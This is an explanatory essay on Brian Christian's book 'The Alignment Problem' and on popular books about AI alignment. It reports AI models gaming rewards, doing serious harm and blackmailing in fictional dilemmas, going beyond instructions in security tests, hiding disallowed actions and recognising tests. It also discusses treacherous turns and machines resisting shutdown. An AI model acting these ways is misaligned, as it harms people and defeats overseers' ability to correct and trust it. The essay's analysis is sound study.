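# Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem" and what popular books do for the field of AI alignment

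## What is "The Alignment Problem", and what was it written to do?

*The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* is a nonfiction book by the American writer Brian Christian, which W. W. Norton published in October 2020. It describes the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want, mostly through the stories of the researchers who work on it.

The problem in the title comes from machine learning. Programmers of ordinary software write out what the program should do. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data or experience, and its builders control only the examples they give it or the goal they set. In *Brian Christian*, an interview with Wood (2024), Christian asked how anyone can be sure that such systems "are learning the right things from the right examples". AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers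 or users intend, and the term also refers to research on that problem.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show what can go wrong. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. If it is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. In both cases the robot does what earns the reward, but the designer left something out of the reward. The same kind of omission can occur in a program that sorts job applications, and some researchers fear that in a system far more capable than people it could end in human extinction.

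Field-building means helping a research field grow by bringing it people, money, institutions and standing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good), used the term when it gave $175,000 to its former programme officer Daniel Dewey. Dewey planned to write summaries of alignment research that would help junior researchers see how to contribute. A popular book might do something similar for a much larger readership.

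### The author, and the field in 2016

Christian studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and later took a master's degree in poetry. His first book, *The Most Human Human* (2011), is about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His second, *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), written with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, is about decision making. Both were bestsellers. He told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that he spent four years researching *The Alignment Problem* and did about a hundred interviews with machine learning researchers.

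Christian had ties to some of the researchers he wrote about. He had been a visiting scholar since 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) works on alignment. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) called him a "longstanding CHAI participant" and listed sixteen CHAI researchers whose work appears in the book.

The fullest account of Christian's aims is in Wiblin and Harris (2021), *#92*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice along effective altruist lines. Christian began working on the book full-time in the second half of 2016, and he dated the field's take-off to two publications from that summer. One was *Concrete Problems*, in which researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned worries about AI accidents into five problems that engineers could start on at once. They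 deliberately left out superintelligent machines because they thought such scenarios led to needless speculation. The other was an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending.

These belonged to two camps that disagreed about priorities. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, Baum (2016) described one group that wanted action now against a machine takeover and another that dismissed the idea as premature and preferred to work on existing AI. Baum suspected that the two had more in common than they thought.

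Christian remembered the standing of safety research changing very fast. He told Wiblin that people who said they worked on safety got a "perplexed reaction" at the 2016 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and that a year later the conference had a day-long workshop on the subject. His account slightly overstates the change, since the 2016 conference already had a workshop called *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that co-sponsored the workshop, counted 29 AI safety papers at the conference. Three of the workshop's five organisers returned in December 2017 to help run Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues' *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Part of what changed was the label, since the 2016 workshop's abstract had presented its subject as "reliability engineering", whereas by 2017 the organisers could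 put alignment in the title.

### The gap Christian saw

Christian compared two earlier books to pulling a fire alarm. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned of existential risk from future AI, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* warned of the harm that algorithms already do. Christian wanted to write about "what comes after we've broken the glass and pulled the red handle". Problems that had been thought experiments in 2013 or 2014 were appearing as real failures, and researchers had begun technical work on them. He also felt that much of the public discussion of AI didn't teach people any AI, so he included what he called a "crash course" in machine learning.

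Christian also ordered the book to win readers over, and he said so openly. The first third covers harms that readers may know from the news: racial bias, hiring tools that screen résumés badly, language software that picks up stereotypes, and errors in medicine. He put these first as "an on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone of an AI with general human abilities. A reader who accepts that a program trained on the wrong data can help put someone in jail has accepted the main idea. The book can then move gradually to more powerful systems, where the same sort of mistake does more damage. By 2021 Christian thought the field could stop using some of its old hypotheticals, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, because it had so many real failures to point to.

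Christian avoided debate in the book. He planned to tell a series of stories and let readers reach the conclusion themselves, persuading them "by osmosis" instead of by point and counterpoint. He gave little space to researchers who thought human-level AI was impossible or a century away, and admitted that he "wasn't that motivated to interview them". He had more than a book's worth of material on what people were actually doing, and he said that people who aren't worried "won't read the book anyway".

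That last reason fits poorly with the on-ramp, which is meant for people who aren't worried yet. Presumably Christian was thinking of people who had considered the danger and dismissed it, not those who had never encountered the idea. But plenty of people in machine learning itself had dismissed it. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, reported often hearing from that community that worries about superintelligence were a distraction from real problems. If a researcher has considered reasons for that view, a book that sidesteps the debate will answer few of them.

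Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, complained instead in *Book review* (2021) that it is "hard to tell whether [Christian] has an opinion" on how serious a threat smarter machines pose. Even where Christian reports that a growing number of researchers think such machines could literally end the world, he does not say whether he agrees. McCluskey had come to the book suspicious of its focus on present-day systems, because he thinks most writers with that focus miss how large a catastrophe smarter machines could cause.

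Christian (2020) openly warns of "potentially existential risks" near the top of his page for *The Alignment Problem*. The book doesn't give his own estimate of the danger, but the interview suggests that it was not alarming. He told Wiblin that he was "more hopeful than not" and expected AI to advance gradually. He also said he would rest easier if several hundred people, rather than the twenty or thirty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were preparing for the most frightening scenarios. A reader who finishes the book moderately concerned has therefore come away with roughly Christian's own view. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater will still call that a fault, but they disagree more with Christian's beliefs than with his writing. McCluskey himself ended by recommending the book to almost anyone as a first introduction to AI risk, and he thought its arrangement encouraged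 readers to wonder whether today's errors are "the tip of an iceberg".

### Readers, careers and a promotion contract

Christian thinks of himself as an ambassador for computer science to the general public, but computer scientists have often been among his keenest readers, and *The Alignment Problem* also attracted data scientists. He seems to have noticed the data scientists after publication more than he aimed the book at them, but he was pleased, partly because there are so many of them. He estimated that AI research is about ten times as large as AI safety research, and that data science is about ten times as large as AI research, since every company now has a data team. Even a firm that sells glasses online has to ask what its software is optimising and whom its data leave out.

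Christian most clearly hoped to change the minds of students. He wanted the book to be "like a signal flare" for undergraduates, or even school pupils, who were deciding what to do with their lives. He suggested other paths besides machine learning research. Someone could take a computer science degree, then a law degree, and go into policy or regulation with the technical literacy the work needs. He also recommended cognitive science and developmental psychology, and thought that neighbouring fields held useful results that nobody in AI had picked up. His example was Julie Shah, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted robots and people to work side by side on a factory line. Shah found that military and medical researchers had long studied how to train human teams, and that no one in robotics was using their methods.

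Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $60,859 with Christian to support the book's promotion, in the hope that it would "generate interest in AI alignment among academics and others". The contract shows that a major funder of AI safety thought a popular book was worth paying to promote. It is not evidence that the funder shaped the text, because it did not cover the writing. Christian's book was not the only one to get such support. According to Good Ventures' *Press Shop*, a publicity firm received $17,000 in January 2020 to publicise *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy later gave £29,700 towards Christian's Oxford doctorate on human preferences.

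### One project or two?

The book works as an on-ramp only if a biased risk score and an uncontrollable superintelligence are the same kind of problem. When Christian began the book, he suspected that fairness research, which studies bias, accountability and transparency in machine learning systems already in use, and long-term safety research were "really part of the same project". Both try to make a system do what we want, whether it is a six-parameter formula behind a parole recommendation or a language model with 100 billion parameters. He says about half the people he tried this idea on agreed and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems* and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agreed early on and thought the two were closely related even at the technical level.

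Christian's best illustration is the Uber test car that killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in 2018. As he understood it, all the pedestrians in the car's training data used crossings. The software kept switching between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and recomputed the woman's path from scratch each time. Image recognition fails on women of colour for a similar reason, because its training data under-represent part of the world. Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) reflects the same thinking. The organisers wanted to bring the two communities together, and they listed fairness next to reward hacking, which is what the robot does when it disables its vision. Amodei and colleagues were more guarded in *Concrete Problems*, where they strongly supported work on fairness but described accidents as "another class of problem".

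One can make the strongest case against a merger while accepting the shared mechanisms. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, defines alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants. Solving it would let developers choose whether their systems produce sexual content or comment on politics, but whether they choose well is a separate matter. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Christiano feared that if companies held up bland, inoffensive chatbots as alignment's great successes, people who found the chatbots annoying would turn against alignment altogether. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%, so he thought such a backlash could do great harm. He was writing about corporate content policy, not fairness research, and he was happy to use existing systems as test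 beds. But his reasoning also applies to fairness, since a parole program can do exactly what the agency that bought it wants and still treat people unjustly.

People on the fairness side describe the divide with safety differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes it as a difference between control and justice. Safety researchers look for wrongly specified objectives. Researchers in AI ethics, the paper's broader term for fairness work, ask whose interests the objective serves and look for remedies in institutions and regulation as well as in code. Some also resent the competition for attention. Sarah Myers West objected, in AI Now Institute's *OpenAI's chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety*, that a focus on controlling future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon".

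Christian knew that his phrase about making systems do what we want leaves "we" largely undefined. He had planned a tenth chapter on people who want different things, but dropped it when the book was already about eighteen months late. So the hunch seems sound as a claim about engineering, but it is much less useful for deciding who gets to set the goal.

In 2021 Christian thought this view had aged well, since more people had come round to it than had moved away. There is some support for that. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, warned against setting the field's priorities by the split between near-term and long-term research, and Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, answered Christiano by denying that the two kinds of work are disjoint. Working habits have changed less. Roytburg and Miller traced who wrote papers with whom across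 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Only 9.5% of the papers matched keywords from both. The camps are less separate than those figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used both vocabularies across their work. Christian was also talking about opinion, which co-authorship measures poorly, since a researcher can believe that the problems are one and still write papers only with colleagues from the same department.

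## What does the book teach, and how well has it aged?

Christian divided the book into three parts of three chapters each. *Prophecy* covers systems that learn to make predictions from examples, with chapters on representation, fairness and transparency. *Agency* covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, with chapters on reinforcement, shaping and curiosity. *Normativity* covers getting machines to do what people want when people can't write down what that is, with chapters on imitation, inference and uncertainty. In the first part, the designer has to choose the right examples. In the second, the designer has to choose the right reward, and in the third, to build a machine that can work out the reward from people.

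### Prophecy: the patients with asthma

In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network, a program of many simple linked units, to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. His colleague Ambrosino was using the same data to train a different kind of model, which produces rules a person can read. He noticed a strange rule that classified patients with a history of asthma as low-risk, meaning they could go home.

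They took the rule to a group of doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous that the doctors put patients with both straight into hospital, often into intensive care. The extra care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

An example with invented numbers shows the danger. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary care, but intensive care lowers that to 5%. The hospital's records contain only the 5%, so a model trained on them will correctly predict that patients with asthma do well. If the hospital then uses the prediction to decide whom to send home, it removes the care that made the prediction true, and the death rate among patients with asthma rises to 20% or higher. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would all come from patients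 who had received the extra care.

Caruana realised that his neural network must have learned the same pattern, and that nobody could have seen it there. He decided against releasing the network, because deleting asthma from its inputs would have fixed only the one error he knew about. Twenty years later he had models that were both powerful and readable, and he found that they also rated chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 as good signs, for the same reason. The story makes a good case for transparency because the network would have passed the usual test of accuracy on held-back records.

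### Agency: the bicycle that rode in circles

Christian told Wiblin and Harris about one of his favourite examples of a badly chosen reward. In the 1990s, a group of Danish researchers wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. If they had rewarded it only for arriving, the program would have learned nothing until it got there by luck, so they added small rewards for progress towards the goal. When they came back after a long weekend, the program was riding in circles as fast as it could.

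If each step towards the goal earns 1 point and each step away earns 0, a lap of 20 steps, 10 towards the goal and 10 away, earns 10 points and brings the bicycle back to where it started. If the goal is 50 steps away and reaching it earns 100 points, a straight ride earns 150 points and ends. Sixteen laps earn 160, and the program can keep circling. Circling was also easier to learn than riding in a straight line.

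Adding intermediate rewards so that a learner can find its way to a distant goal is called reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a rule for doing it safely:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is the bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′. The potential, Φ, is a score the designer gives each situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a point is worth if it comes one step later. For the bicycle, if Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, a step towards the goal now earns +1 and a step away earns −1, so a lap earns 10 − 10 = 0.

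When γ = 1, the bonuses along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because everything in between cancels. A lap of any shape therefore earns no net bonus, since it ends where it began. Every route from the starting point to the goal earns the same 50 bonus points, however much it wanders, so the bonus helps the learner find the best route but cannot change which route is best.

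Christian's broader lesson from this is to reward states of the world instead of actions. When the young daughter of his friend Tom Griffiths swept rubbish off the floor, Griffiths praised her sweeping, and she tipped the rubbish back out to sweep it again. He should have praised the clean floor. The mathematical guarantee is narrower. It ensures that the added hints do no harm to the original reward, but if that reward leaves out something that matters, the shaped one does too. Christian described repairing rewards as a game of whack-a-mole, and he was inclined to agree with Russell that people should stop writing them by hand.

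*Agency* also contains a good deal of psychology and neuroscience. One chapter explains temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Friday and lowers it to 60% the next day, the forecaster can learn from the change without waiting for Friday. Dopamine cells in monkeys had puzzled neuroscientists because they fired when a monkey found unexpected fruit but stopped once the fruit became predictable, even though the monkey still wanted it. Peter Dayan and his colleagues recognised this pattern as temporal difference learning. Another chapter covers a DeepMind program that played dozens of Atari games but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before earning any points. Researchers got it to make progress by giving it a bonus for seeing new images. Later, another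 group put a television screen in a maze, and their novelty-seeking program stopped in front of the screen and stayed there.

### Normativity: the backflip

Few people could describe a backflip in terms of the forces on a robot's joints, but nearly everyone can recognize one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used that ability to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

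The robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to score the robot's movements so that the preferred clips get more points. Meanwhile, the robot uses ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as many predicted points as it can. The person compares clips of its new attempts, and the process repeats.

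To learn from a choice, the predictor needs a formula that connects points with preferences. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Only the difference between the totals matters, as with the ratings of two chess players. If clip A has 2 points and clip B has 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. With a gap of 3 points, the chance is 95%. If the person picks B in the first case, training raises B's score and lowers A's, because the predictor had given that choice only a 27% chance. The researchers also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

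The robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. The researchers gave that feedback themselves. For more standard tasks they hired contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of *Qbert*. Still, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

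A learned reward can have loopholes too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of what they wanted. In the tennis-like game *Pong*, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and rallied endlessly. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changes.

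Christian found the backflip result very encouraging, partly because the researchers hadn't expected it to work. He was less sure how far the approach would extend. He admitted that asking people which of two imaginary front pages from 2030 shows a happier world is much harder than asking them about backflips.

The method has spread widely since Christian wrote the book. By 2021 he was following work at OpenAI, by Daniel Ziegler and others, that used human feedback to train language models to write summaries. In this version, a person compares two answers to the same request instead of two clips, a reward model learns to predict the choice, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and the technique is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christian later co-wrote *Reward Model Interpretability via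 Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which examines which one-word answers reward models score highest and lowest.

### What is thin or missing

The most obvious gap is the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Christian sent the manuscript to his editor in October 2019, and once it was typeset the following spring, he could only replace a passage with one that filled the same space. A couple of months later, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3, and Christian was surprised that simply enlarging an existing design had worked so well. The book's language chapters therefore concentrate on word embeddings, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Christian said he would include much more on transformers if he were starting again. The book doesn't explain how a chatbot produces a sentence, but the backflip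 chapter explains an important part of how companies train chatbots to be helpful.

A less visible gap in the book concerns goals that arise inside a trained system. Christian gives an excellent example but doesn't fully connect it to modern AI. In the early 1990s, David Ackley and Michael Littman built a small simulated world of creatures that could eat, hide, reproduce and fall prey to monsters. Each creature inherited a reward function from its parents, with some mutations, and spent its life learning to satisfy it. Creatures that liked trees survived because trees hid them from the monsters. But as they grew older, they became so good at staying near trees that they never left to find food, and they starved. Evolution never removed this trait because they starved after they had reproduced.

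In that world, evolution selected for survival and produced creatures that wanted trees. Training might similarly select for good behaviour but produce an AI system that pursues something else, which happened to go along with good behaviour during training. The difference would show up only when the system became more capable or its surroundings changed. Alignment researchers call this an inner alignment problem, and it is a large part of why some of them fear that a system could pass every test and still be dangerous. The tree story illustrates the problem, but readers who don't already know the idea will probably remember the story and miss the warning.

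Christian dropped a tenth chapter about people who want different things, and he told Wiblin and Harris that this subject was perhaps the next frontier. He pointed to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

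The backflip formula has the same problem. Suppose three people compare answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, so a reward model that learns from all three people will give the answers equal scores, and their disagreement is lost from the scores. Christiano and colleagues avoided this with the backflip by giving the feedback themselves, but they suspected that inconsistency between contractors had hurt some of their Atari results.

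The book also gives little space to conflicts of interest between groups. Christian thinks of climate change as an alignment problem, because societies chose to maximise things like profit and left the sea level out of the reward. Wiblin objected that people have known about the mistake for a long time, and that it persists because some groups benefit from it. Christian called this "totally fair" and said the same dynamics would probably affect advanced AI.

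### Christian's 2021 forecasts

Christian also told Wiblin and Harris where he thought AI was going, a view he had mostly kept out of the book. He worried less about AI that deceives people than about what he called "bullshit". A system needs some idea of what is true and of what its listener believes in order to lie, but it can bullshit by saying whatever works. He compared this to an OpenAI robot that was supposed to move an object to a particular spot and instead moved it to where it only looked right from the camera. He expected deception to become a serious concern eventually, but only after "a long slog" through errors like that.

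He seems to have got the order right. Chatbots were notorious for making up facts and references well before there was much evidence of deliberate concealment. But the slog was shorter than his phrase suggests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the behaviour that Anthropic's researchers now investigate. Those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is also what separates a lie from bullshit in Christian's sense.

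Christian hoped that researchers would catch deception by looking inside neural networks. In 2021 he thought the tools for this were about five years behind the most capable systems, because researchers had developed them on image recognition and AI had moved on to transformers. The tools have not caught up in the way he hoped. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues explain that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, and Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. The need for such tools has grown because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more.

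His forecast that progress would stay within the current paradigm has held up better. Developers still begin by training a large neural network to predict text, then adjust its behaviour with further examples and reinforcement learning. Christian also expected text prediction to reach its limits, because people speak to achieve something, and filling in missing text doesn't teach a system to do that. The growth of reinforcement learning partly supports him, but text prediction still shapes behaviour a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave one of Anthropic's Claude models extra training text, consisting of documents about the company's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. In one test with a fictional dilemma, the model's rate of serious misbehaviour fell from 65% to 19%.

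The gradual progress that Christian expected, often called a slow takeoff, has also continued so far, but the forecast is now less secure. The most likely route to a sudden jump is AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for that. The evaluation group METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

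Christian's most important judgement was that researchers "sort of are up to the task" of aligning present-day systems. Some people close to the work would still agree. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and is pessimistic only about later ones.

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* are a good test of the claim because they examine a case where the backflip method was no longer enough. For Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's feedback training of this kind used ordinary chats. That had worked while people mainly used the models to chat, but it did not prepare the models to act as agents, which use software tools and carry out tasks on their own. In fictional dilemmas, they sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the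 obvious remedy, training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour brought the rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma instead of facing one itself, did just as well. The advice examples also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests, which gave the researchers more reason to think the model had learned something general. The same work also shows that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

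Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Problems have also appeared outside fiction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes security tests by a British government institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The tests ran without some of the usual safeguards, so they show the model's dispositions more than what ordinary users would encounter.

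Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, but admitted that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review that relied on Anthropic's own report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". On that reading, Christian was right that present systems would be reasonably safe, but the alignment research he admired is only part of the reason. The main reason is the models' limited capability, which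 will offer less protection as they improve.

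## How does it differ from "Superintelligence", "Human Compatible" and later books?

Christian's book mainly reports what researchers have been doing, while most popular books about the dangers of advanced AI argue for a conclusion. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people could take control of the future away from them. Stuart Russell agreed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger was real and proposed a different way to build AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for everyone to stop trying to build machines that capable.

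| Book | How the author tries to persuade | Standing with machine learning researchers | What the author asks of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Philosophical argument and thought experiments | A philosopher from outside the field | Take the problem seriously and support early research |
| *Human Compatible* | A critique of current AI, with a mathematical alternative | Co-author of a standard AI textbook | Help build machines that are unsure what people want |
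| *The Alignment Problem* | Stories about researchers and their experiments | A science writer with ties to Berkeley | Learn the subject, and perhaps join the work |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Analogies, fables and an extinction scenario | Early writers on AI risk, outside mainstream machine learning | Support an immediate halt |

### Bostrom's three premises

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently. He had already stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the usual illustration. A brilliant machine that makes paperclips or computes decimals of π need not realise that its goal is silly and take up art instead. On this view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals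 but doesn't supply them. David Hume thought much the same about human reason. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Bostrom's thesis with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer's hope that reasoning might bring moral insight.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) objected that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence presumably includes the ability to ask which goals are worth having. A machine that never questions its goal of making paperclips has only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to an end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

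Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defended the argument. It might survive because a machine deciding whether to give up its goal of making paperclips would have to judge the alternatives by some standard, and the standard it already has is the number of paperclips. So it could understand every objection to its goal and still keep that goal.

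That reply seems right, but orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. It doesn't tell us how likely a company is to end up with a machine that has a terrible goal, and companies that train their models on human writing aren't choosing goals at random. Müller and Cannon also concede that merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

Bostrom's second premise, instrumental convergence, is that most goals make the same few things useful. Whatever a machine is trying to do, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. As a toy example, suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on lets the machine choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, the top-ranked one will require staying on 75% of the time. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the figure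 is 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved similar but more general theorems, in which most reward functions favour keeping options open.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, answers that an agent won't necessarily do what would help it achieve a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would pursue power even if that permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad thinks the known cases of training gone wrong fall far short of that. In one, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests.

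Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position in between. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that it may predict little, since one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can stop you, and such agents are the ones that worry Bostrom. But Thorstad stays out of the bank because he firmly holds other values. The premise therefore depends on whether training can give machines such values, which nobody can settle by reasoning about goals in general.

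The third premise is that a much more capable machine could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. This depends largely on how fast capabilities grow. If one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and capabilities double every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable.

The usual objection is that progress will be gradual, so people would see early failures and fix them, and no single system would get far ahead of the rest. Wiblin made part of this case when he interviewed Christian, saying that clumsy attempts at deception would give researchers something to debug. Bostrom's answer is the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and shows its real abilities only once nobody can interfere, so the early warnings might never come. Still, the premise of a sudden leap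 has had the least support from events so far, because progress has been fairly continuous. It may be harder to dismiss a slower version in which many systems with the same hidden flaw gradually take over work that people used to check.

In "Superintelligence", Bostrom asked machine learning researchers to worry about machines unlike any they had built, but said little about the ones they had built. Russell tried to fix that omission in "Human Compatible".

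### Russell's uncertain machines

Many AI researchers learned their subject from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, so Russell was hard to dismiss as an outsider. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's Berkeley centre, wrote in his summary for the Alignment Newsletter that Russell meant *Human Compatible* to explain AI to the public, persuade AI researchers to change how they work, and recruit academics from other fields to study how behaviour reveals preferences. Russell thought his book differed from *Superintelligence* because it explained how existing techniques work and proposed a technical solution.

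In "Human Compatible", Russell argues that AI research has pursued the wrong goal. Researchers have judged a machine's intelligence by how well it achieves its objectives, and they have usually given it a fixed, known objective. King Midas made the same mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so people can't count on being able to switch off a machine that is pursuing its objective.

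Thorstad tried the cancer example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best. It refused to infect anyone and explained why. He concludes that a system that understands human morality won't need to be given goals in such a crude form. This is a fair point against the example, but a weaker one against Russell's worry, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it knows what people would object to, but not how it would act. The Claude models that did serious harm in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas could presumably have given a similar answer.

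Russell's alternative has three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out what the second principle does. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which value is correct.

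- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the robot keeps the possible gain and avoids the possible loss. Asking scores 4 points more than acting because the person prevents an expected loss of that size. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person has information it lacks, not because anyone programmed it to obey. A robot with a fixed objective would have nothing to learn from being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the result holds whenever the person chooses rationally and the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

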